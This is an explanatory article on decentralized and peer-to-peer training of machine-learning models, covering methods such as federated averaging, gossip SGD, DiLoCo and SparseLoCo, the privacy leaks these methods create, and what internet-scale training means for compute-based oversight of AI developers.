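# Decentralized and Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning and the Oversight of Training Compute

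## What is decentralized machine learning, and why do overseers of AI watch computing power?

Decentralized machine learning means training one model on many machines that may be far apart, have different owners and lack a common operator. It has long been used to train on data that its holders cannot or will not hand over, such as hospitals' patient records. Since about 2024, a number of startups have applied the same idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers otherwise train these models in data centers with thousands of specialized chips.

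Those data centers matter to people who want to oversee AI because a building full of chips is hard to hide and easy to measure. Several laws and many proposals therefore use computing power to identify who is training powerful models and to set rules for them. Training that needs no such building could undermine this approach, though how much depends on some details of how models learn.

### How machines train a model together

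A model is a large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses its parameters to compute a probability for every possible next token. The parameters start random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, expresses the error as a single number called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

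To find the right change, the computer calculates for every parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Each parameter then moves a short way against its slope:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer chooses. Each such move is called a gradient step, and a large training run takes hundreds of thousands of them.

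A single machine would need far too long for this, so developers commonly put a copy of the model on each of many machines and give each copy a different share of the text. The copies have to stay in agreement. For example, a toy model might have one parameter, set to 1.0, and train with a learning rate of 0.5 on two machines with equal shares of the text. The first machine computes a gradient of 0.4 and the second a gradient of 0.2. If each applies its own gradient, one copy moves to 0.8 and the other to 0.9, leaving two different models that have each learned from half the text. If the machines first exchange gradients and use the average, 0.3, both copies move to 0.85, exactly the value one machine would have reached by processing all the text in one step.

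The exchange involves a lot of data because a gradient contains one number for every parameter. With 10 billion parameters at 32 bits each, a machine has to send 40 gigabytes at every step. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a speed of 200 gigabits per second for the network inside a cluster, at which the transfer takes under two seconds. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives 60 megabits per second as a typical consumer upload speed, at which the transfer takes about an hour and a half. This difference in speed is the main technical reason large-scale training developed inside single buildings.

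### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and for language models there is a simple estimate:

C = 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains where the 6 comes from. Passing a token forward through the model to get a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward from the error to the gradient takes about twice as many, or four more. If the developer trains on the same text several times, each repetition counts toward the total.

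The startup Prime Intellect and contributors on several continents trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula includes only the active ones.

FLOP measures an amount of computation, whereas FLOP/s measures how fast hardware does it. A small cluster can reach the same total as a large one by running longer. The total doesn't depend on where the machines are or who owns them.

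### Who coordinates, who owns, who holds the data, who may join

Writers use "decentralized" to mean several things. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, by Singh, Lu and colleagues, distinguishes between decentralizing data, computation and coordination, and an arrangement can have one of these without the others. Whether someone controls who can join also matters for oversight. The main training arrangements differ on these four points.

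| Arrangement | Who coordinates? | Who owns the hardware? | Who holds the data? | Who may join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single data center | One developer | The developer or its cloud provider | The developer | Nobody else |
| Multi-site training | One developer | The developer or its cloud providers | The developer | Nobody else |
| Federated learning | Usually a central server | The participants | The participants, who keep it | Those whom the organizer admits |
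| Gossip learning | Nobody; neighbors exchange models directly | The participants | The participants, who keep it | Depends on the network |
| Permissionless network | Shared software rules, often with a founding company behind them | Many independent parties | Usually public text, which participants download | Anyone with suitable hardware |

The first two rows, training in one building and multi-site training, differ only in geography. Developers spread training across sites mostly to get enough electricity. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the largest runs of that time well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, an amount that is very hard to obtain at one location. OpenAI used several data centers for GPT-4.5, as Google did for Gemini 1.5, but a regulator with a question about either model still has only one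 company to ask.

In federated learning, participants train a model on their own machines, keep their data, and send only model updates, usually to a central server that combines them. Singh and colleagues object that whoever runs the server controls access. Gossip learning has no server, and each participant averages its model with those of a few neighbors. A permissionless network also lets anyone join. Kryś and colleagues describe designs in which a newcomer needs no approval from a central authority because the other nodes (the machines of the other participants) check its work.

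Real projects often don't fit neatly into one row of the table. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that as of 2025 no training protocol was fully decentralized, although developers had said they were aiming for that. A project may use chips from dozens of volunteers while one startup writes the software, picks the data and decides when to begin.

Kryś and colleagues also propose calling training "distributed" when it runs across distant pools of hardware under one central coordinator, and "decentralised" when it runs on hardware that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. They classify training runs by the number of parties and places involved. Grok 3 was trained by one party (xAI) in one place, GPT-4.5 by one party in many places, and INTELLECT-1 by many parties in many places. They found no example of many parties training in one place and marked that case with a question mark.

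The distinction between distributed and decentralized training is worth keeping, but "distributed" is ambiguous because engineers have long used it for any training on more than one chip, which now includes every large model. "Multi-site training" is clearer. Training is decentralized when the hardware belongs to several independent parties. Ownership is a firmer test than coordination, which comes in degrees.

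Other authors use "decentralized" more broadly. Epoch AI also applies it to a single company's linked data centers, and adds "over the internet" when it means pooled hardware from many owners. Dong and colleagues likewise include both cases, which they call "organizational" and "community-driven" decentralized training. A report that decentralized training has reached some new scale may therefore concern Google's private fiber-optic links or a few hundred strangers with graphics cards, which would have very different implications for a regulator.

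### Open weights are a separate matter

Decentralized training is also easy to confuse with open weights, the publication of a finished model's parameters for anyone to download. The two often occur together, since many decentralized projects aim to produce models that everyone can use, but neither requires the other. A single company can train a model and then publish the weights, as Meta did with the 816-billion-parameter model described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). A group of hospitals could train a diagnostic model together and never share it outside the group.

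The Marin project shows how open a project can be without being decentralized. Marin began at Stanford University in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit. In August 2026 it began to train a language model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for any one token. The project made the architecture, the data and a forecast of the result public (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*), and anyone could follow the run live. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) calls it the largest open and live training run in history. Pretraining ended on November 5, 2026, after 18 trillion tokens, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026).

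The formula gives 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, some forty times the figure for INTELLECT-1. The whole run used 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at one cloud company, CoreWeave. A foundation's gift paid for it, and a team of ten managed it. Outsiders could watch the run but not contribute chips. Dial's figure of 46.1 million tokens per step implies about 390,000 steps in roughly 80 days, or one every 18 seconds. Training could not keep that pace if every step had to wait for home internet connections.

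Marin was about as easy to oversee as a training run can be, with a named team, a known supplier and a schedule that the project announced in advance. Any difficulties that open weights create for overseers come after training, when copies circulate. Even then, Kryś and colleagues argue, running a large open model for many users requires specialized hardware, which is mostly in large clusters and costs more than most people can afford. Decentralized training creates difficulties earlier, while the model is still being trained.

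### Why compute became a lever

An AI model needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared these as points where a government could intervene, and rated compute the most promising. They came from OpenAI and several universities and policy institutes, and they disagreed about which controls would be desirable. But they agreed that compute has four properties that make control feasible.

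The computing power used to train advanced models is detectable because training takes thousands of chips in a facility that can cover several football fields and needs heavy cooling and a large power supply. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Sastry and colleagues note that someone could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and that a satellite image of the roof does not show which models are running below. To learn that, an overseer needs reports from the operator.

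Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by cutting its power. Two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. By contrast, once someone publishes an algorithm or dataset, copying it costs almost nothing. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Third, computing power is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed to work out what size of model a cluster could train in a given time. There is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent. The EU's AI Act relies on this kind of measurement when it presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.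 Marin's run used about a quarter of that.

Finally, few firms can make the hardware. Sastry and colleagues reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips using lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and that Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-center graphics chips. The Nvidia figure dates from 2023 or earlier and may be out of date. Broadcom, which supplies Google's rival TPU chips, doubled its shipments of TPU computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But the argument does not depend on a monopoly, because a regulator can deal with a handful of suppliers nearly as well as with one.

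Sastry and colleagues argue for control that starts with compute, before a model exists, because rules for finished models come too late for the gravest risks. A single copy of a model runs on modest hardware that is very hard to find, and thieves can steal even a model that its developer keeps private. They accept that compute is an imprecise tool for oversight, since some narrow models could be dangerous with little compute, and better algorithms reduce the amount that any given ability requires. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, so their approach covers only industrial quantities of compute.

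Oversight through compute also assumes that the hardware is in one place. Sastry and colleagues define a cluster as any hardware that works as a single system, even if the parts are far apart, but observe that in practice the parts sit together because communication over distance is inefficient. Engineers have been working to change that. Kryś and colleagues stress that the newer training methods reduce the need to keep compute in one place, but not the need for compute itself. Epoch AI judges that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the leading companies. If it came close to them, the same 10^25 operations could take place on hardware in many countries, under many owners, with no single large facility to inspect.

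## How can many machines learn one model without a central server?

Training without a central server developed out of federated learning, which uses one. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning for phones, which hold photos and typed messages that are useful for training but that many owners would not want to upload. Later methods keep the paper's idea of averaging models, but the participants do the averaging among themselves.

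### Federated averaging

In federated averaging, a server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data, usually for many gradient steps, and sends back the changed parameters. The server then takes an average in which each phone counts in proportion to its data:

new model = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × modelₖ

Here nₖ is the number of training examples on phone k, and n is the total for all the phones in that round. So a phone with 300 examples counts three times as much as one with 100. The server then sends out the new model, and the next round begins.

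If each phone took only one gradient step, averaging the phones' models would give the same result as averaging their gradients. Taking more steps on each phone before averaging reduces communication, which matters for phones that upload at 1 megabyte per second or less and take part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging needed a tenth to a hundredth as many rounds of communication as training that averaged after every step.

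Averaging whole models does not always work. In one experiment, averaging two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters produced a bad model. When both networks had started from the same parameters, the average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging always has this shared start because every phone in a round receives the same model.

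The weak point is the server. Its connection carries the traffic of all participants, and they have to trust whoever runs it.

### Averaging with neighbors

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, analyzed a method that needs no server, decentralized stochastic gradient descent. ("Stochastic" means that each gradient comes from a small random sample of the data.) Every node keeps its own copy of the model. In each iteration it computes a gradient on its own data, averages its model with those of its neighbors, and applies the gradient to the result:

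new xᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ − η gᵢ

Node i has parameters xᵢ and gradient gᵢ, and η is the learning rate. The entry Wᵢⱼ of the mixing matrix W is the weight that node i gives to node j's model, and it is zero if the two nodes are not connected. Each row of W adds up to 1, and any two nodes give each other the same weight, so averaging does not change the mean of the models across the network. A node can compute its gradient while its neighbors' models are still arriving, so some of the communication adds no extra time.

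Lian and colleagues proved that, over a long enough run, this method takes about as much total computation as training with a server, and that n nodes finish nearly n times as fast as one. The busiest machine also has much less to send and receive, because a node in a ring exchanges data with only two others in each iteration, while a server exchanges data with all n nodes. On slow networks, in tests with up to 112 graphics chips, the decentralized method ran up to ten times faster than the centralized ones. However, the number of iterations needed before their guarantee applies grows with the fifth power of the number of nodes, and it grows further if the nodes are slow to agree.

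### How fast the nodes agree

Agreement is easiest to study when peers only average their numbers and compute no gradients. Suppose four peers are connected in a ring and start with the numbers 8, 0, 0 and 0. In each round, every peer replaces its number with the average of that number and its two neighbors' numbers. The mean is 2, and the distance from agreement is the square root of the sum of the squared differences from 2.

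| Round | Peer 1 | Peer 2 | Peer 3 | Peer 4 | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 2.07 | 1.78 | 2.07 | 0.26 |

The distance falls to exactly a third each round. In general, a round multiplies the distance by at most λ, the second-largest eigenvalue of W in absolute size (the largest is always 1 and belongs to the mean, which doesn't change). Agreement is very slow when the spectral gap, 1 − λ, is near 0 and almost immediate when it is near 1. For a ring of four or more peers with equal weights, λ = (1 + 2 cos(2π/n)) / 3, so a ring of four has λ = 1/3 and a gap of 2/3.

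For a ring of 100, the same formula gives a gap of about 0.0013. The disagreement that fades most slowly, in which one side of the ring is too high and the other too low, then takes about 830 rounds to shrink to a third. A peer's number needs 50 rounds to have any effect on the opposite side. More connections speed up agreement a great deal, as the following figures for 100 peers show. The grid has ten rows and ten columns and wraps around at the edges.

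| Network of 100 peers | Neighbors per peer | Spectral gap | Rounds until disagreement falls to a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.0013 | about 830 |
| Wrapped grid | 4 | 0.076 | about 14 |
| Everyone connected | 99 | 1 | 1 (agreement is complete) |

A peer in the ring sends about 1,700 copies of its model by the time disagreement has fallen to a third, while a peer in the grid sends only 56. The ring therefore needs by far the most communication to reach agreement, even though it looks like it needs the least.

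The connections can also change from round to round. Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates*, extended the analysis to such networks, including one in which a single random pair of nodes averages at a time. If any of the 100 peers can pair with any other, 100 of these exchanges reduce the expected squared distance to a little over a third of its initial value. One round of the ring also involves 100 exchanges but can leave more than 99% of the squared distance. However, this random pairing requires every peer to be able to find and reach every other one.

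### When the nodes hold different data

Participants rarely hold similar data. Hospitals treat different patients, and people type different things on their phones. Suppose one hospital's data alone would put a parameter at 0 and another's would put it at 10, so the best shared value is 5. Even when both hospitals have reached 5, the first hospital's gradient pulls its copy down and the second's pulls its copy up. Averaging across all participants cancels the two pulls, but averaging with a few neighbors cancels them only partly, and the copies drift apart again at every step. A smaller learning rate reduces the drift but slows training.

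Koloskova and colleagues worked out what this costs. For problems with a single well-defined optimum and a fixed network, the number of iterations needed grows roughly as

σ² / (nε) + (ζ + σ√p) / (p√ε) + (1/p) log(1/ε)

if one leaves out constants that describe the shape of the loss. The target error is ε, σ² measures the random noise in the gradients, and ζ² measures how far the nodes' gradients differ at the best shared model. The network enters through p, the share of the squared distance that a round of averaging is sure to remove, which is 1 − λ².

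The first term contains neither p nor ζ. When the gradients are noisy, that term dominates and a sparse network barely slows training. With little noise, the term in ζ/p matters, and it is about 56 times larger on the ring of 100 than on the grid. Koloskova and colleagues also proved that a tighter analysis cannot remove this dependence, because for some problems the method needs the extra iterations on any fixed network that falls short of complete averaging. Their tests with 25 nodes matched the theory. Without noise, a tenfold increase in ζ² multiplied the number of iterations by about √10 on a ring or grid. With strong noise, neither the network nor the data differences had a visible effect.

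The drift disappears if the model is large enough to fit every participant's data perfectly, because all the gradients then vanish at the same point and ζ is zero. The tests used simple least-squares problems, so they provide little evidence of how close a real neural network comes to this case.

### Fine-tuning by sending almost nothing

Gossip averaging requires nodes to send a lot of data when they train language models, because they exchange whole models. Repeated averaging also dilutes each node's contribution as it crosses the network. *SeedFlood* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) avoids both problems for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for particular tasks.

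Their method estimates the slope of the loss without calculating a gradient. A node picks a random direction z in the space of all parameters, shifts the model slightly forward and then slightly backward along it, and measures the loss both times. Dividing the difference between the two losses by the distance between the two shifted positions gives a single number α, the slope in that direction. The node's update is α times z. The node produces z with a random generator, which always gives the same output from the same starting number, or seed. Any node with the same generator can rebuild z from the seed, so a node only has to send the seed and α, however large the model is.

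An average of many such updates no longer fits into one seed and one number, so Kim and colleagues use flooding instead of gossip averaging. Each node applies every new message and passes it once to each neighbor, until all nodes have received all messages and made identical changes. Rebuilding a full-size direction for every message would soon overwhelm the nodes, so they take directions from a small shared set that they renew periodically. A node adds up the α values for this set and then changes the model in one operation. With thousands of messages, this ran up to about 2,000 times faster than rebuilding each direction separately.

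When 16 clients in a ring trained OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, SeedFlood required 400 kilobytes per connection for the whole run. Ordinary gossip training of the same model required 526 gigabytes, which takes about half a day to send at 100 megabits per second. SeedFlood's task performance was 4% lower on that model and as little as 1.1% lower on Qwen3-1.7B. The gradient-based gossip method that used the least data sent 9.4 megabytes and scored two to three percentage points below SeedFlood.

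SeedFlood did relatively better in larger networks. When Kim and colleagues increased the number of clients from 16 to 128, keeping the total amount of data the same, the gossip methods they tested got worse while SeedFlood held steady or improved. More clients try more directions at once, which makes the combined estimate less noisy. With 16 clients, SeedFlood needed three to five times as many iterations as gradient-based methods that train only a small set of added parameters, but this gap shrank as the network grew.

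The savings don't carry over easily to training a language model from scratch. Fine-tuning starts with a model that already works, but pretraining at scale with slopes estimated from random directions is still an unsolved problem. Flooding also takes longer in a sparse network, since a message in a ring of 128 machines needs 64 hops to reach every machine.

### What the updates give away

The original reason for training this way was to let people keep their data, but the updates they send depend on that data and can reveal it. McMahan and colleagues gave an example in 2016. In a simple model with one set of parameters for each word, only the parameters for words in a user's text have a nonzero gradient, so the update reveals which words the user typed. For neural networks, an attacker can use gradient inversion, a search for inputs that would have produced the observed gradient. An attacker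 with a more modest aim can use membership inference to find out whether a particular record was in the training data.

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) concluded in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* that removing the server does not improve privacy. Many authors had assumed it would, because no single party would then see everything. But every participant in a peer-to-peer network sees its neighbors' individual models, which are heavily influenced by the neighbors' own data, whereas an ordinary participant in federated learning sees only the average over all participants. In a chain of five users, for instance, the first user receives the second user's update at 1/2 of its strength and the fifth user's at 1/54.

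In experiments with image classifiers, Pasquini and colleagues found that a curious neighbor could identify training records more accurately than a curious participant in federated learning. The advantage disappeared only when all the copies of the model had become the same. Adding connections made the individual models less revealing, but it also gave an attacker more of them to compare. An attacker connected to all of a victim's neighbors can work out which model the victim started the step with, subtract it from the model the victim sends, and obtain the gradient. Pasquini and colleagues rebuilt recognizable training images this way. In a federated network, only the server is in a position to do this, while in a peer-to-peer network many participants may be. An attacker who also sends false updates can do more.

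El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024), in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, showed that participants can recover data from people they have no direct connection to. In the ring of four, peer 2 is connected to peers 1 and 3, who begin by sending it their numbers, 8 and 0. After one round peer 1 sends 2.67, which peer 2 knows to be the average of peer 1's number, its own and peer 4's. Peer 2 multiplies by three and subtracts 8 and its own 0, which leaves peer 4's number, 0. In a larger network, each message adds another equation, and a participant who knows the connections and weights can often solve for many of the unknowns after collecting enough messages. Training makes this harder because the gradients change at every step. El Mrini and colleagues therefore had to assume that a node's gradients stay similar for a while, but they still reconstructed data from distant nodes.

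The belief in a privacy advantage has not gone away. *P4* (2024), a proposal for personalized peer-to-peer learning, lists better data privacy than federated learning among the potential benefits. The most direct reply to Pasquini and colleagues came from Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*. They calculated how much an attacker learns about the average participant's gradient and ranked four arrangements, from the most leakage to the least:

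1. a server that sees every update
2. peers that see their neighbors' updates
3. peers that see only a combined update from their neighbors
4. a server that sees only the combined update of all participants

They confirmed the order in a ten-client experiment with gradient inversion. They also criticized the earlier paper's membership test as unreliable and found that two such tests gave conflicting results.

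The disagreement is mostly about whom to distrust. Pasquini and colleagues object that peer-to-peer learning gives ordinary participants a view they would not have in federated learning. Ji and colleagues answer that if the server itself may be spying, it is better for each spy to see only a few neighbors. Both points are correct, and both papers find the least leakage where a server receives only a combined update. But the calculation by Ji and colleagues probably understates how much peer-to-peer networks leak, because it counts only one exchange. By that calculation, a peer in the ring of four learns two-thirds of what a spying server learns. El Mrini and colleagues showed that with a second message, the peer can learn everything.

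### What secure aggregation and differential privacy protect

The combined updates in this ranking rely on a cryptographic technique called secure aggregation. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The individual updates then look like noise, but the random numbers cancel in the sum. The sum hides each update less well when a participant has few neighbors, because it then combines few updates. Two cooperating attackers can also arrange to receive sums that differ only by the victim's update, and subtract one from the other to recover it. Pasquini and colleagues found that peer-to-peer learning with secure aggregation protects against curious participants as well as federated learning does only if every participant is connected to every other, which requires each one to carry as much traffic as a server.

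Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from the messages, whatever method they use. Each node caps the size of its gradient, so that no single record can change it much, and adds random noise. *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues, 2025) uses a version based on how hard it is for an observer to tell which of two datasets, differing in one record, a network trained on. The training is μ-private if this is at least as hard as telling whether a single random draw came from a bell curve centered on 0 or one centered on μ, each with a standard deviation of 1. Noise σ times as large as the biggest change one record can cause gives μ = 1/σ, so more noise means more privacy, but it also makes the model less accurate.

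A trusted server can protect participants' data with much less noise, because it can add the noise once, to the average. Without one, each participant must add enough noise to hide its data by itself. With 100 participants, the average then contains ten times as much noise for the same protection.

Peer-to-peer networks can recover some of this loss. The strictest analysis, local differential privacy, assumes that the attacker reads every message in the network. If the attacker is one participant who sees only its own messages, the noise that other nodes add along the way also protects a distant node. Bellet and colleagues found that earlier calculations had understated this effect. For nodes one or two steps apart, earlier methods showed no benefit over the strictest analysis, while theirs showed up to a tenfold gain. At three or more steps, their bound on the leakage was at least a hundred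 times tighter than the earlier one.

They also designed a training method, MAFALDA-SGD, in which each node coordinates the noise it adds at different steps so that the noise harms the final model less. On a house-price prediction task, over a network of 148 Facebook users, the method's error was on average 31% lower than that of the other private methods at the same level of privacy. This holds even under the strictest assumption about the attacker. Noise therefore gives peer-to-peer learning a privacy guarantee that the absence of a server does not provide by itself.

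### Where these methods are used

Federated learning is already used in everyday products, the best known being Google's phone keyboard. Learning without a server was still mostly a research subject in 2025 and 2026, and the models were small. Bellet and colleagues used a network with a single hidden layer of 64 units for their house-price test, and the largest model in the SeedFlood experiments has 1.7 billion parameters. Serverless learning suits groups that have private data but no operator they all trust. For example, Bellet and colleagues tested their privacy calculations on networks that included the 271 independent servers behind PeerTube, an open-source alternative to YouTube.

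Most large language model runs have little reason to use gossip. They train largely on public text, so participants' data does not need to stay where it is. Inside a data center, the network is fast enough to compute an exact average at every step, so developers gain nothing by letting the copies differ. Over the internet, gossip removes the bottleneck at the server, but each node must still repeatedly send its neighbors a model of many gigabytes, and the copies still disagree afterward. Projects that train large models across the internet have mostly kept the exact average but computed it less often, with many local steps in between, much as phones do in federated averaging.

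## How can distant machines train a large model over ordinary internet connections?

Most projects that pool machines over the internet use data parallelism, in which every node holds a full copy of the model. Ordinary connections are far too slow for the copies to average their gradients after every step. Epoch AI estimated how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over a connection of 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 21 trillion bits, so a node would need about 8 days to send one gradient and receive another. Training takes about 235,000 steps, so the run would take about 5,000 years. Keeping each exchange under ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

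The time that goes into communication is roughly

number of synchronizations × bits per synchronization / connection speed

Participants can do little about the speed of their connections, so engineers have looked for ways to synchronize less often, send fewer bits each time, and keep the nodes computing while the data travels.

### Fewer synchronizations

When the machines are servers instead of phones, federated averaging is called local SGD. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that it needs no more gradient computations than averaging at every step, up to a constant factor, while cutting the number of exchanges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps. For a run of 250,000 steps, that would be up to a 500-fold reduction. The proof covers convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the lowest loss. Training a neural network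 is not a convex problem, so whether the method would work for language models had to be tested experimentally.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it to language models at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "distributed low-communication", and one round of the method goes as follows:

1. All nodes start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each node takes H gradient steps on its own text. These "inner steps" use AdamW, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter separately.
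3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from θ. The difference is its pseudo-gradient, the total change since the last synchronization.
4. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients to get Δ.
5. Every node applies Δ to θ in an "outer step" with momentum, and the next round starts from the result.

Momentum is a running total of past updates, m, in which older ones gradually fade. The outer step is

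m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

where α is the outer learning rate and β sets how slowly the past fades. With α = 1 and β = 0, this is plain averaging of the models.

Suppose a parameter starts the round at 1.0 and two nodes move it to 0.6 and 0.8. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.4 and 0.2, so the average, Δ, is 0.3, and plain averaging would move the parameter to 0.7. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.9, values that Google's researchers have used, the first outer step is 0.23, a little smaller than the plain-averaging step of 0.3. If Δ stays at 0.3 every round, the step grows to 1.2, four times the plain-averaging step. If Δ keeps switching between 0.3 and −0.3, the size of the step settles at only 0.18. Momentum therefore speeds up movement in directions that stay consistent between rounds and slows it in directions that keep reversing.

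In Douillard and colleagues' main experiment, eight nodes trained a model with 150 million parameters and synchronized every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for synchronizing at every step with the same data and compute. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make the next token as hard to predict, so lower is better. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps gave a perplexity only 2.9% higher than synchronizing every 50. Whether the nodes had similar text or each had its own topics also made little difference, although such differences can slow gossip training considerably.

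DiLoCo's advantage over ordinary training probably came partly from the choice of baseline. The every-step baseline processed eight times the usual amount of text per step, and very large batches make ordinary training less efficient. Ordinary training on the same data in eight times as many normal-sized steps lowered perplexity to 14.72, but took eight times as long. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) later compared the methods with the batch size tuned separately for each. DiLoCo with eight copies then did slightly worse than ordinary training at every model size tested.

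With 500 steps between synchronizations, Epoch AI's example needs about 470 exchanges. Each still takes 8 days, so the run would last ten years.

### Smaller messages

The simplest way to shrink a message is quantization, which stores each number in fewer bits. INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 8 bits per value. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) used only 4 bits, one for the sign and three for a power of two. The nodes still computed their gradients and added up the messages in 32 bits, and the researchers saw no loss of quality in models of up to a billion parameters.

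Sparsification goes further by leaving most values out. In top-k sparsification, a node sends only the k largest values and their positions. Used carelessly, this damages training, as Douillard and colleagues found with DiLoCo. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) saw the same damage in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. They suspected the outer momentum was the cause, because the few large values sent stay in its running total and dominate later rounds.

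Their own method, SparseLoCo, drops the outer momentum and uses error feedback, which means that each node keeps what it did not send and adds it to the next message. In each round, a node with pseudo-gradient Δ updates its store of unsent changes, e, and works out its message, s:

e ← βe + Δ

s = Q(Top-k(e))

e ← e − s

Q stands for quantization. All nodes then subtract α times the average message from the shared parameters.

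For example, a node with four parameters might have the pseudo-gradient (0.9, 0.5, −0.2, 0.1) but be able to send only one value. Ignoring quantization, it sends 0.9 and stores the rest. If the next pseudo-gradient is (0.3, 0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and β is 0.95, the store becomes about (0.30, 0.88, −0.39, 0.20). The node now sends 0.88 for the second parameter, which includes most of the 0.5 it held back. Small changes that repeatedly go in the same direction therefore add up and are eventually sent.

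The store also provides much of the effect of momentum, since both accumulate past changes. In a test with 512 million parameters, removing DiLoCo's outer momentum raised the final loss from 2.760 to 2.868. Sarfi and colleagues then gave each node its own momentum and deleted the largest 25% of its entries after every round, much as top-k sending removes the largest entries from the store. The loss was 2.761, so the deletions barely reduced the benefit of momentum.

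How much this saves is easy to calculate. SparseLoCo divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and picks the largest values in each. If it sends 64 of them, each needs 12 bits for its position, because 2¹² is 4,096, and 2 bits for its value:

- without compression: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits
- with compression: 64 × (12 + 2) = 896 bits

The message is about 146 times smaller, shrinking from 288 gigabytes to about 2 for a model with 72 billion parameters. Most of the remaining data is positions, and a more efficient code could shorten each one from 12 bits to a theoretical minimum of 7.4. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) found that codes close to this minimum took too much extra work, so they used the plain 12 bits to train a model of this size over the internet.

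The following results are for a 512-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens across eight nodes. DeMo, a rival method, compresses its messages but sends one at every step. Each total is the message size multiplied by the number of synchronizations.

| Method | Message size | Synchronizations | Total sent per node | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, every step | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | about 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
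| DeMo, 0.78% of values | 10 MB | 2,445 | about 24 GB | 2.83 |
| DiLoCo, every 15 steps | 512 MB | 163 | about 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of values | 5.5 MB | 163 | about 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of values | 17 MB | 163 | about 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo came close to ordinary training while sending about a nine-hundredth of the data. The best amount for a node to send lies between the extremes, because a node that sends almost nothing passes on too little of what it learned, and one that sends almost everything empties its store of unsent values and loses the benefit of momentum. Sending randomly chosen values instead of the largest ones raised the loss from 2.70 to 2.98. Two bits per value worked as well as 32, but training failed badly with one bit.

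A drawback of sparse messages is that their sum takes up more data than a single message, because each node picks different positions. In the simplest arrangement, every node downloads every other node's message, so each node's downloads grow with the number of nodes. The Covenant AI team, to which Sarfi and Lidin both belong, has its nodes upload to commercial cloud storage, which can serve many downloads quickly. Home connections also tend to download faster than they upload.

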